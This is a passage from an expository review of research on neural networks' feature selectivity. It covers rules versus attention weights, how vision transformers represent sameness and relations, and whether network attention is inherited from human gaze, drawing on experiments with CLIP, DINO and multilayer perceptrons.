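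When learning Type V, an ordinary network at first acts as if it had a one-feature rule, even without such preparation. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught this type to 207 people and 207 small networks, giving each network the same sequence of objects as one of the people. The first feature gives the right answer for six of the eight objects, and the other two are exceptions. When the order of the objects was random, 48 per cent of people followed that feature alone by the third of five blocks, and 25 per cent had also learned the exceptions. By the final test, 44 per cent of people and 41 per cent of networks had learned them. When the researchers introduced the exceptions gradually, these figures rose to 65 and 51 per cent.

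Rubruck and colleagues attribute the order of learning to how the networks train. A network first learns the feature that accounts for most of the labels, and its representation of the other features shrinks. Features that produce almost no activity also produce almost no correction to the weights, so the network is slow to recover the ones needed to classify the exceptions. The networks have in effect learned an attention weight near zero for those features, which doesn't require a stored rule.

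### How to tell a rule from an attention weight

The dax test can fail to distinguish a similarity model from a rule user if the model's attention weight on one feature is near zero. With a weight of 2 on colour and 0 on shape, the model has an 88 per cent chance of calling the green circle a dax in both the zero-shot and the partial-exposure conditions. Its propensity is therefore 0, the score of a perfect rule user, although it stores every example and compares the green circle with all of them. The transformers that followed the rule in their weights could have used either a rule or this kind of similarity comparison.

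Varying the number of examples would be a better test. Even when the similarity model attends only to colour, it adds up resemblances across examples, so their number matters. If it has seen one green diamond and ten purple objects, its chance of calling a green circle a dax drops to 42 per cent. A learner that uses the rule "green things are daxes" should still call it a dax.

A network might come to prefer the more common label, so an experiment should keep the numbers of daxes and feps equal. Researchers could use many shades between green and purple, show one green shade labelled "dax" far more often than the others, and then test new shades close to it, including some near the boundary. If the network compares objects with remembered examples, the repetition should make "dax" more likely for those new shades. If it applies a fixed condition, their labels should depend only on which side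 of the boundary they fall. Hofmann and colleagues' test with the word "pepulative" comes close to this, and GPT-J's choice there matched the frequent neighbour.

To test learning in context, researchers could also put a neutral marker between the examples and the question, then block the attention heads from carrying information from the examples to any position after the marker. A model that compares the new object directly with each example should fail. A model that has already condensed the examples into a condition at the marker could still answer, but so could one that has stored a weighted average there, as Lepori and colleagues' account would allow. Researchers would still need the repetition test to distinguish those two.

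## Whether networks represent a relation apart from the objects it joins

Colour and shape each belong to a single object, so a network can pick out a dax by giving one of them more weight. Sameness, however, is a relation between two objects, and neither has it alone. If selection is only perceptual, a network's judgment that two objects match should depend on how they look and fail for objects unlike the ones in training. If the network has learned an abstract rule, the rule should also apply to new objects.

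High accuracy on new objects can't by itself show that a network represents a relation apart from the objects it joins, since the network might reach the right answer in several ways. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines how vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, compare objects internally.

### Two tasks with coloured shapes

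In the same-different task, each image contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The right answer is "same" if both shape and colour match, and "different" otherwise. The networks trained on 6,400 images, half of them "same" and half "different". Two objects of the same colour never had identical pixels, and the objects' positions shifted slightly from image to image, so a network could not succeed by comparing single pixels.

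In the harder task, relational match-to-sample, the network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two green circles and two purple diamonds count as "same", because the objects match within each pair. A green circle with a purple star and a red square with a blue cross also count as "same", because neither pair matches. Two green circles and a red square with a blue cross count as "different". The network has to compare the results of two comparisons, and the objects in one pair need not resemble those in the other. Children under six find such tasks difficult.

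Lepori and colleagues gave this training to five networks already trained on other images and to one that started from random weights. CLIP had learned from captioned images, the ImageNet network from images with category labels, and DINO, DINOv2 and MAE from images alone. The table shows each network's accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Earlier training | Images in earlier training | Same-different | Same-different, realistic scenes | Relational match-to-sample |
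|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The realistic scenes were computer-generated images of solid objects on a table, sometimes rotated or partly hidden. Only CLIP could apply what it had learned from flat shapes to these scenes without further training. A version of CLIP with larger patches scored 95.8 per cent on the same-different task and 90.5 per cent on the harder one when tested on flat images with new shapes and new colours.

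CLIP's judgments carry over to new objects fairly well. DINOv2 did just as well on the familiar kind of image, but its judgments did not carry over to realistic scenes.

### From attention within objects to attention between them

Each object covered four patches, so Lepori and colleagues could calculate, for each attention head, the share of attention from an object's patches that went outside the object. A score near 0 means the head mostly moves information within objects, and a score near 1 means it mostly moves information elsewhere.

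CLIP has 12 layers, numbered from 0. On the same-different task, attention within objects peaked at layer 3 and attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6, where the network switched abruptly from mostly local heads to mostly global ones. In later layers, the objects' patches attended almost entirely to the background, which may serve as storage space. On the harder task, attention between the members of a pair peaked at layer 5 and attention between pairs peaked later, the same order one would choose in a hand-designed solution.

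Lepori and colleagues call the early layers the perceptual stage and the later ones the relational stage. DINOv2 also has both stages, though less distinctly, and the ImageNet network has them loosely. DINO and MAE mix local and global heads throughout, and the network that started from random weights has almost no local heads.

In the table, DINO and MAE scored 87.7 and 93.4 per cent on the harder task without the two stages, so a network can do well without them. Having the stages also doesn't guarantee a comparison that works on unfamiliar objects, since DINOv2 went through both on the realistic scenes and still performed at chance.

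### Finding where a network keeps colour

Attention weights show which patches exchange information, but not what they exchange. To find that out, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of a network's activity that carries a given property. The method starts from a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, in this case that the network extracts each object's shape and colour, compares the shapes, compares the colours, and answers "same" if both match. If the hypothesis is right, replacing only the colour part of an object's representation should affect the answer in the same way as changing the object's colour in the image.

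The difficulty is that colour may have no units of its own. Suppose two units represent objects like this:

| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Green diamond | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Purple circle | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Purple diamond | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The sum of the two units' activations depends only on colour and their difference only on shape, although neither unit represents colour alone. One can change the green diamond's colour to purple by replacing its sum with that of the purple circle and keeping its difference. The sum and difference are then both −2, which gives activations of −2 and 0, the same as for a purple diamond.

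Apart from a scale factor, taking the sum and difference amounts to rotating the axes. Distributed alignment search learns which rotation to use and which of the rotated coordinates to swap:

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} M R\,(h_s-h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ is the activity for the object to be changed and $h_s$ is the activity for an object in another image. $R$ rotates the axes, $M$ keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the rest to zero, and $R^{\top}$ rotates back. Training adjusts only $R$ and $M$, not the network's own weights, until the swaps change the network's answers as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers then try the swaps on new images.

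Because the search learns from the network's answers, it might find a way to force the right answer without finding colour, a problem critics have raised with the method in general. In the same-different task, Lepori and colleagues guarded against this by taking the new colour from an image with the same correct answer as the original. For example, if the original shows a green diamond and a purple diamond, the purple comes from another image whose answer is "different". Copying that image's answer would change nothing, but copying its purple should change the answer to "same". They also tried copying from the wrong object, which produced the predicted answers no more often than chance. The safeguard was weaker in the harder task, where copying an answer could have worked about half the time.

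In CLIP's early layers, the search found separate subspaces (sets of directions in the network's activity) for shape and colour, so swapping one property left the other intact. From layer 5 onward, the swaps did no better than chance, probably because the network had already used the information. DINOv2 gave similar results, while the other networks separated the two properties less well.

Networks that separated shape and colour more cleanly also did better on combinations of the two that were missing from their training. But this comparison covers only six networks, and those with the cleanest separation had also seen the most images.

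### Comparing colours that do not exist

Once researchers know which subspace of a network represents colour, they can replace an object's colour with an artificial vector that matches no real colour. Lepori and colleagues took images of two objects that differed only in colour and put the same artificial vector into the colour subspace of both objects. If the network compares whatever vectors are in that subspace, its answer should change to "same". They also put two different vectors into matching pairs, which should change the answer to "different", and repeated both tests with shape.

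Artificial vectors made by summing two known objects' representations worked best, and averages of two partly worked. Vectors with each coordinate drawn at random from a realistic range had limited success, and vectors of random noise had none. CLIP's comparison therefore works without a memorised list of colours, but only on vectors fairly similar to those of real colours.

The failure with random noise is hard to interpret. A perfectly abstract comparison would work on any two vectors, but the noise may have caused the failure by disrupting later layers, just as ablation can when it sets a unit to an unusual value. Similarly, people can't compare two colours outside the visible spectrum, but this doesn't mean they lack the concept of sameness.

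The harder task allows a more direct test, because the network needs some record of whether each pair matches before it can compare the pairs. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe could read this almost perfectly from CLIP's activity. Lepori and colleagues then added the probe's direction for "different" to the activity of a matching pair. When they did this at layer 5, the network reliably behaved as if the pair did not match. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect.

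In later layers, the probe could still decode the relation from the network's activity, but intervening on that activity no longer controlled the answer. By then the network may already have passed the information to the computation that compares the pairs.

The result at layer 5 is the best evidence in the study for an abstract relation. The same direction worked for pairs with many different colours and shapes, which a separate record for each kind of object could not explain. The intervention also worked extremely well in DINOv2. It worked much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE networks, although all three scored at least 87 per cent on the task. Those networks may represent sameness differently for different objects, which could not be seen from their accuracy alone.

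### What happens when a stage is missing

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the two stages help by trying to produce them in networks that started from random weights. They trained these networks on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, and added two terms to the training loss. One rewarded the network for representing shape in one half of its activity at layer 3 and colour in the other half. The other rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, then between the objects of a pair, then between pairs.

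| Task | Added to training | New images, familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | Nothing | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Same-different | Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Same-different | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Relational match-to-sample | Nothing | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Relational match-to-sample | Separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Relational match-to-sample | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
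| Relational match-to-sample | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either addition was enough for the simple task, but the harder task needed both. (Elsewhere the paper gives 91.4 per cent instead of 94.1 for the network with both.) When the researchers tested the parts of the attention reward separately, attention between the two objects of a pair was the essential one. Every network that lacked that part stayed within five points of chance on the harder task. A network given only that part and the reward for separating shape and colour scored 85.6 per cent.

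These experiments are better evidence than the comparison of pretrained networks because the researchers changed the stages while keeping the training images the same. The result was incomplete, though, because accuracy fell by almost 17 points on new combinations of familiar shapes and colours. A network that had learned a rule applying to any objects would not have lost so much accuracy. The researchers also gave the network a great deal of help by specifying which properties to separate and in what order to compare things.

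Lepori and colleagues suspect that CLIP and DINOv2 acquired the stages because they were trained on so many images. DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as many images as its predecessor, DINO, which fits this explanation, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

### The same network can learn either solution

In a much simpler network, the outcome can depend on training alone. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained multilayer perceptrons with one hidden layer to judge whether two symbols were the same. Each symbol was a random list of numbers, and the test used only symbols absent from training.

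They first built a solution by hand. If each symbol is a single number, $a$ or $b$, four hidden units are enough to compute

$$f = |a+b|-\rho\,|a-b|$$

where $\rho$ is a large positive weight and a positive result means "same". If both symbols are 3, the second term disappears and the result is 6. If they are 3 and 1 and $\rho$ is 5, the result is 4 − 10 = −6, so the answer is "different". The formula is right about every matching pair, whatever the number. It makes mistakes on pairs that differ only slightly, and with $\rho = 5$ it is right about 87 per cent of random pairs that don't match. Larger values of $\rho$ reduce these mistakes.

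Whether a network learned something like this depended on its learning richness, Tong and Pehlevan's term for how much its internal representations change during training. In rich networks, the hidden units came to resemble those in the hand-built solution. The theory predicts about 97 per cent accuracy on new symbols after training on only five symbols, regardless of how many numbers represent each symbol, and simulations agreed closely.

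In lazy networks, the hidden units barely changed. The networks could still learn the task from statistical differences between matching and non-matching inputs. For example, the sum of the numbers in an input varies more when the two symbols are the same. But the networks needed many more training symbols, and the theory allows the number of symbols needed to grow with the square of the list's length.

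Tong and Pehlevan call the rich solution conceptual and the lazy one perceptual, because the lazy one is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. This sense of "perceptual" has nothing to do with attention. The difference also appeared in image tasks, where richer networks needed fewer examples to judge whether two patterns of black and white squares were identical, or whether two shapes were the same after rotation. With pairs of photographs from unfamiliar categories, richer networks generally did better too, but the richest did worst, possibly because it memorised its training images.

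These results fall outside Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that classical multilayer perceptrons cannot judge sameness for unseen symbols. The proof does not apply because Tong and Pehlevan represented a symbol with the same numbers in both places. Li and Webb did the same with their tokens, so their perceptron might well have passed a test with unseen tokens.

### A geometric test of abstraction

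Neuroscientists have a more general test of whether a representation is separate from the circumstances in which it appears. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) train a linear decoder, or linear probe, under some conditions and test it under others, whereas an ordinary probe is trained and tested on examples of every condition. They call the decoder's accuracy under the test conditions cross-condition generalization performance.

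For example, a researcher might train a decoder to distinguish matching from non-matching pairs of circles and test it on pairs of diamonds. The table shows two hypothetical ways a network could represent the four kinds of pair.

| Pair | Separate units | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Non-matching circles | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Matching diamonds | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1) |
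| Non-matching diamonds | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

An ordinary probe gets a perfect score on both. With separate units, it only has to give positive weights to the first and third units and negative weights to the others. But a decoder trained only on circles learns nothing about the third and fourth units, so with separate units it performs at chance on diamonds, scoring 50 per cent. With the shared direction, it scores 100 per cent on diamonds, because it learns that a positive first number means "matching", which is true for both shapes.

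A representation can pass this test and still keep information about the objects. In the right-hand column, the second number distinguishes circles from diamonds, but a linear decoder cannot group matching circles with non-matching diamonds. Bernardi and colleagues point out that if the four points move far enough out of their common plane, a decoder can make that grouping too, while the original decoder can still carry over from circles to diamonds. Their recordings from monkeys showed both properties. The animals performed a task in which the rules for four pictures changed together without warning, and three brain areas represented the current set of rules in a form that passed the test.

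The geometry can also distinguish strategies that can lead to the same accuracy, and *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses it for this purpose.

### How several tasks produce abstract geometry

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked what kind of training leads to such representations. They began with five hidden variables, which are like the properties of a berry, such as its colour and size. They scrambled these variables into an input with nearly 200 dimensions, in which only about 4 per cent of the units were active at a time. A decoder trained on half of the possible berries did much worse on the other half.

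A network received this scrambled input and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once, such as whether a berry is edible. Each task divided the berries by a different weighted sum of the five variables. The researchers then trained a decoder to perform a new task from the network's last hidden layer, using half of the possible berries, and tested it on the other half. When the network had learned only one or two tasks, it had discarded most of the information the decoder needed. When it had learned eight, the decoder was more than 90 per cent accurate.

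This happens because the tasks overlap. With $P$ tasks and $D$ variables, the answers depend on only about $\min(P, D)$ independent quantities, and training strengthens a component of the activity with that many dimensions. If there are five variables, training on two tasks strengthens a two-dimensional component, which can't contain all five. With eight tasks the component has five dimensions, and the simplest way to support all eight answers is to represent the variables themselves.

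This worked only if the tasks shared those variables. When each task divided the space into a grid and assigned the cells to "yes" or "no" at random, the network did not recover the variables. It did recover them from a mixture of 15 ordinary tasks and 45 random ones. The result also held for pictures of simple shapes and chairs that a pretrained network had first processed, but only partly for types of chair missing from training.

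However, the variables in these experiments are properties of single objects. Sameness is not a weighted sum of two objects' properties, so there is no particular reason to expect a network that learns many tasks about colour and size to represent it. Johnston and Fusi's reasoning implies that a network should develop a general representation of "same" if several of its tasks depend on sameness. The harder task in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* requires something like this, because the network has to use the relation within each pair to answer a further question.

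### Relations in vision-language models

Psychologists often use another version of relational match-to-sample, in which matching by relation and matching by appearance give different answers. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave this version to models that process both pictures and text. Each trial shows the model two sample pictures with the same made-up name. One might contain a small, a large and a small circle, and the other a small, a large and a small triangle. The model then chooses which of two new pictures has the same name. One new picture repeats the pattern of sizes with new objects, while the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

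When the models had to answer immediately, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relation every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 42.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32.2 per cent. Within open-weight families, larger models tended to choose it more often. In the Gemma-4 family, the rate rose from 26.3 per cent for the smallest model to 100 per cent for the largest. Minegishi and colleagues compare this variation in preference to the way children move from matching objects to matching relations as they grow up.

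The perfect scores are partly due to easy pictures. When the samples shared only the number of objects, GPT-5.4 chose the relation 82.5 per cent of the time. Slight random variation in colours and sizes also made models, especially small ones, less likely to choose the relation, even when the objects stayed in the same broad categories. A rule defined over "small" and "large" should not depend on a few pixels, so either the rule or the categories it uses must still depend partly on appearance.

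Early layers generally represented pictures with the same objects as similar, and later layers represented pictures with the same relation as similar, which resembles the perceptual and relational stages in CLIP. No layer of the smallest Qwen3.5 model represented pictures with the same relation as similar in this way. It still chose the relation 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, although it would have chosen the familiar objects if it had followed its most similar representations. The similarity of a model's representations is therefore an imperfect guide to its choices.

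Minegishi and colleagues then looked for attention heads that affect the choice in one Gemma-4 model. They took two versions of a prompt, one with the relational picture as B and the other with it as A, and copied a head's output from the first into the second. Most heads had almost no effect, but a few shifted the answer strongly. Setting the three strongest relational heads to zero reduced how often the model chose the relational picture from 100 to 50 per cent.

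This doesn't show that those heads represent the relation. A head that only passes on the answer "A" or "B", after other parts of the model have compared the pictures, would produce the same result. The strongest head is in layer 28 of 30, where one would expect such a head. Removing the three heads also hurt performance more than removing random ones on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles whose answers are not single letters, so they probably do more than choose a letter, though this doesn't show what they represent.

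With the three heads disabled, the model still chose the relation 100 per cent of the time if it could first reason step by step in words. Such reasoning also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 42.5 to 99.9 per cent. Once a model has described the pattern in words, it can apply the description to new objects, whatever its visual layers represent.

Two other studies support a partial separation between relations or roles and the objects that fill them. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extracts vectors for visual relations from a multimodal model and uses them to solve analogies with relations that were not part of the training. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* describes how Qwen2-VL uses an object's position as an index. Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 determine which position to describe next, and heads in the following layers retrieve the colour and shape there.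 When the researchers swapped the indices of two objects, the model reported the wrong object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

The indices are symbol-like, but the look of the objects interferes with them, whereas an ideal index would work equally well whatever it points to. With 16 objects in a grid, the model described the missing one correctly 79 per cent of the time if the objects were distinctive, but only 59 per cent if many of them shared colours and shapes. The indices were also weaker in the crowded, repetitive scenes. Replacing them with average indices from the distinctive scenes raised accuracy to 70 per cent, so the weak indices caused about half of the loss.

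### What would settle the point

No study covered here has combined the two strongest tests by finding the direction for "same" with one set of objects and then using it to change a network's answers about another set. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* trained its probe on the same 256 objects that appeared in the test. The probe's success shows that one direction works for all those objects, but not that it would work for others.

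A researcher could train the probe only on pairs of circles and squares, then intervene on pairs of letters or photographed chairs. The researcher would need to know the network's training images to be sure that these objects were new to it. If the intervention changed the answers as often for the new objects as for the old ones, the network would represent the relation apart from the objects. If the intervention became less effective as the objects became less similar to the originals, the network's representation of "same" would still depend partly on appearance.

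Changing the property that matches would be even more informative. The researcher could find the direction using pairs that share a colour but not a shape, then test it on a task where only shape matters. A pair that matches in colour need not look anything like a pair that matches in shape, so resemblance could hardly explain a success. The experiment should use two pairs of objects, as in the harder task, so that the relation within one pair is not the final answer. A direction that only pushed the network toward answering "same" would then give the wrong answer about half the time.

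## Whether the selectivity is taken over from human perception

A network can select the same features as people without having acquired its selectivity from them. A beak, for example, helps both people and networks distinguish a parrot from a cat. Resemblance alone therefore can't show that a network's selectivity came from people. Varying how much human influence goes into training gives better evidence.

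### How human attention could enter a network

Labels are the most obvious way for a network to pick up human selectivity. People call a mug a mug whatever its colour, so a network that has to reproduce their labels learns to ignore the colour of mugs. Captions can pass on more, because someone who writes "a dog chasing a red ball" has chosen a few of the many true things one could write about a photograph. The photographs themselves also reflect human choices, since people tend to point cameras at faces and put the interesting object near the middle. Researchers can also train a network directly on human behaviour, such as eye movements or judgments of similarity.

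The rival explanation is that people and networks encounter the same regularities in the world. Edges tend to mark the boundaries of objects, and animals with beaks tend to have feathers. Any successful system might learn to use such regularities. If so, removing the labels and captions but keeping the same images should make little difference to which features a network selects. The influence of how people frame photographs is harder to rule out, because a photograph reflects both the world's regularities and the photographer's choices.

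### Comparing maps of the useful regions

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared the image regions that matter to people with those that matter to networks, using 25 images and six human tasks. In three new tasks, 4,050 people rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The data for the other three came from existing recordings of eye movements as people viewed images freely, searched for an object, or searched for conspicuous things.

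The six human maps differed considerably, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.86, so Langlois and colleagues also calculated a weighted combination that captured as much as possible of what the maps shared.

The networks' attention maps mostly came from passive attention methods, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a trained network's answer and don't require attention heads. The best map came from AlexNet, one of the oldest and simplest networks in the study. Its correlation with the shared human map was 0.71, higher than the best correlation with any single human task (0.36 to 0.65).

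The method used to make the maps explained 35.9 per cent of the variation in how well they matched people, compared with 25.3 per cent for the network's architecture and 1.5 per cent for the training images. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces a network's answer back to individual pixels, had an average correlation of 0.51 with the shared human map, compared with 0.38 for maps from attention modules built into the networks. Part of the match may come from the method itself, since guided backpropagation tends to bring out edges, which also attract people's eyes.

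Langlois and colleagues then tested whether these regions help people recognise images. They multiplied each image by a network's map, which darkened the regions that mattered least to the network, and showed the result to people for 200 milliseconds. People recognised the content better when the map came from the same image than from a different one. The advantage was larger for the network maps that most resembled the human maps.

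They also tested the reverse, masking images with human maps and giving them to the networks. They took the category that a network ranked first for the original image, found its rank $r$ among all $N$ categories for the masked image, and calculated

$$\frac{N}{r+N}$$

With 1,000 categories, a network that still ranks the category first scores 0.999, and one that ranks it 250th scores 0.8. For every type of human map, scores were higher with an image's own map than with another image's map.

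The masking tests are stronger evidence than the correlations. People tend to look near the middle of any picture, so two maps can correlate just because both favour the middle. The masking tests help control for this by using maps from the wrong image, which would usually favour the middle too. They show that people and networks can use many of the same regions. This would be expected if networks had borrowed from people, or if those regions contained the most information. The study can't separate the two explanations because all the networks had learned from labelled photographs.

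These networks are older, but later ones don't necessarily resemble people more. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 in which passive maps became less like human attention as networks became more accurate.

### Human gaze and vision transformers

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, found that networks trained without labels matched people better than networks trained with them. The reverse would be expected if labels passed on human selectivity. They trained 36 vision transformers on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Half learned to predict the human labels. The other half used DINO, a method without labels in which one copy of the network sees small and large crops of a photograph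 and learns to match another copy's output for the large crops.

The researchers treated the peak of each attention head's map as the head's gaze point, and compared these points with the gaze of 104 people who had watched a 77-second video. The comparison used the five heads in each network that best matched people. The 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to the typical human gaze as individual adults were, with no statistically significant difference. The networks trained with labels were much further away, although they had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs.

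The match held for other films with human actors, but was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films. The most human-like group of attention heads spent 92 per cent of the time on faces in clips where adults spent 65 per cent. When two boys talked to each other, adults' eyes moved back and forth between them, while these attention heads mostly stayed on one boy. The networks processed each frame separately, so they had no information about movement.

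These heads also favoured the odd item in displays where one item differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation. Mehrani and Tsotsos had found that image transformers generally did not do this, and Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier networks' training on labels.

This is good evidence that human labels are not necessary for human-like gaze. It is weaker evidence that labels are harmful, because the two training methods also differed in their objective and their use of crops. It also does not rule out the framing of photographs as a cause. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, Yamamoto and colleagues found 98 with a recognisable human face and 388 with animals whose heads and faces were recognisable. They suggest that the networks learned to detect faces because a feature present in about half of all images is the most informative to check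 for. If so, the networks may favour faces partly because people like to photograph people and animals.

Other methods of training without labels give similar results. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared attention maps with the outlines of the main objects in photographs. In the later layers, maps from a label-trained network and from the caption-trained CLIP matched the outlines much less closely than maps from several networks trained without labels or captions. But CLIP's final-layer maps matched much better when they averaged the attention from all image patches instead of using the attention from a single summary token.

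A poor match can also come from flaws in the maps. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found artifacts, or misleading bright spots, in the maps of networks trained with labels, with captions and with neither. The maps were clearer in a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens designed to remove these artifacts. A network whose map doesn't look human may therefore use mostly the same parts of the image as people do.

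### The same captions, different attention

Christian and colleagues kept the human influence constant by training four networks on the same captions. They varied the architecture by combining two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of decoder, the part that writes the caption. One decoder was a transformer and the other an LSTM, an older recurrent design. They compared the networks' attention with the gaze of 49 people who either described 200 pictures or said what a person in each picture was paying attention to.

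The table gives each network's match with human gaze as a percentage of the average match between two people. The last column is an estimate of how many of the 196 patches in an image received attention.

| Encoder and decoder | Describing the picture | Judging a person's attention | Patches attended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 89.0% | 88.8% | About 195 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 82.5% | 81.3% | About 195 |
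| Convolutional, transformer | 60.3% | 73.8% | 91–118 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 46.8% | 56.6% | 121–148 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18–26 |

The networks that best matched people's gaze hardly selected anything. They could still score well because the measure compares only how the patches rank by attention weight. Weights of 0.0052, 0.0051 and 0.0050 give the same ranking as 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The transformer decoders concentrated their attention more and changed it more between the two tasks, but matched people's gaze less well.

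Human captions therefore do not determine how human-like a network's attention becomes, though the decoders also differed in size and depth. When people described the pictures, a formula that marks visually distinctive regions matched their gaze about as well as the best network. The formula was not fitted to captions or any other human data, so a good match with gaze is weak evidence that a network took its selectivity from human perception.

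Vision-language models can also select different parts of a scene depending on the task, as people do. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked two models from the Qwen and Gemma families, neither specially trained on gaze, to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes. When the task was to find an object that was not in the scene, Qwen's choices correlated more with the gaze of people searching for it (0.45) than with the gaze of people viewing the scene freely (0.19). When the task was to remember the scene, its choices correlated more with free viewing (0.48) than with search (0.35).

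The model must have used knowledge of where such objects usually are, since it couldn't point to the object itself. It could have learned from captions or from the pictures that bottles stand on tables. The models listed places in an order that hardly matched the order in which people searched them, so the models reproduced people's priorities better than their eye movements.

*Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) gives some support to the rival explanation. It trained a model with simulated foveated vision, which is sharp only near the point of gaze. The model learned where to look in order to understand a scene, and it developed human-like eye movements. These matched people's less closely when the model's vision was much more or much less foveated. A similar goal and a similar eye may therefore be enough to produce similar gaze. However, the model still had some human influence, because it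 used language to represent what it understood.

### Training on human behaviour

Networks can acquire human preferences if researchers train them to. In *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (2023), adding human fixations to a driving network's training made its attention maps more like human gaze. On one set of driving videos, the setting that matched human gaze most closely also gave the highest accuracy.

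Training on human attention can pass on habits that have little to do with an image's content. In *Human versus Computer Vision*, Sirotkina (2026) tested four networks trained this way and two older detectors that respond to visual contrast. The networks' maps depended strongly on distance from the centre of the picture, while the detectors' maps depended on local differences in brightness. The networks probably acquired their preference for the centre from people, though the study did not compare matched networks.

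Sirotkina scored each map by how often it ranked a place where someone had looked above a comparison place, so chance was 0.5. For news images that people viewed at home, a map that marked only the centre scored 0.715, higher than all six models, and the best network scored 0.692. After a correction for people's shared tendency to look towards the centre, the centre-only map fell to 0.502 and the networks scored between 0.534 and 0.543. A map based on other people's gaze scored only 0.547, so the networks had learned most of what the images could add to predictions of gaze beyond that tendency.

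The gaze-trained networks that Yamamoto and colleagues tested matched people well on films but did not pick out the odd item in artificial displays. They had learned where people look in natural scenes, but not the human tendency to notice whatever is different. Human gaze is also not always the best guide for a network. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) found that DINO's attention was better overall than a model trained on human fixations at choosing which parts of an image to classify, although DINO used more of the image.

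Similarity judgments would allow a more direct test of feature selectivity, because they can isolate one feature. Suppose people judge a green circle to be more like a purple circle than like a green diamond. Researchers could train one copy of a network on thousands of such judgments and another on the same objects with the answers shuffled. Both copies would then learn two new categories, daxes and feps, with unfamiliar colours and shapes. If only the first copy favoured shape, it would have learned a general preference for shape from the judgments. This would show that networks can take over selectivity from human perception, but not that they do so in ordinary training.

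### Features that people do not learn

The strongest evidence that the selectivity is not taken over from human perception comes from features that networks use and people don't. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) made pictures of objects, each built from 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five segments. The objects belonged to five categories, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Both the object's shape, given by the arrangement of its segments, and a second feature indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole object.

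Each experiment had 25 participants. After training, they saw some objects with the second feature but no coherent shape. When the second feature was the single patch, the single segment or patch size, accuracy on these objects was between 20 and 24 per cent, so people had learned only the shape. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that learned the same categories relied mainly on the second feature.

Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less useful by removing it from 20 per cent of the training pictures, while the second feature still identified every object. The network relied almost entirely on the second feature. People still ignored it in the same three experiments, with accuracy between 18 and 24 per cent. Only the colour of the whole object competed with shape. Of the 25 people, 13 relied on colour when the two were equally predictive, and 18 did when colour was more predictive.

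People's preference for shape does not fully explain this. When no picture had a consistent shape, people scored 98.7 per cent if the colour of the whole object gave the answer and 52.4 per cent if patch size did. They still performed at chance when the answer depended on a single patch or segment, while the network learned all four features. Telling another group what to look for and giving them three seconds per picture instead of one did not help with the patch or the segment.

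The features were large enough to see. In a pilot study, people could remember the position of a highlighted patch to within about a quarter of its width. Malhotra and colleagues think the difficulty lies in memory. To learn which segment matters, a person may have to remember the colours of all five segments and compare them across many pictures, whereas a network isn't limited by memory in this way.

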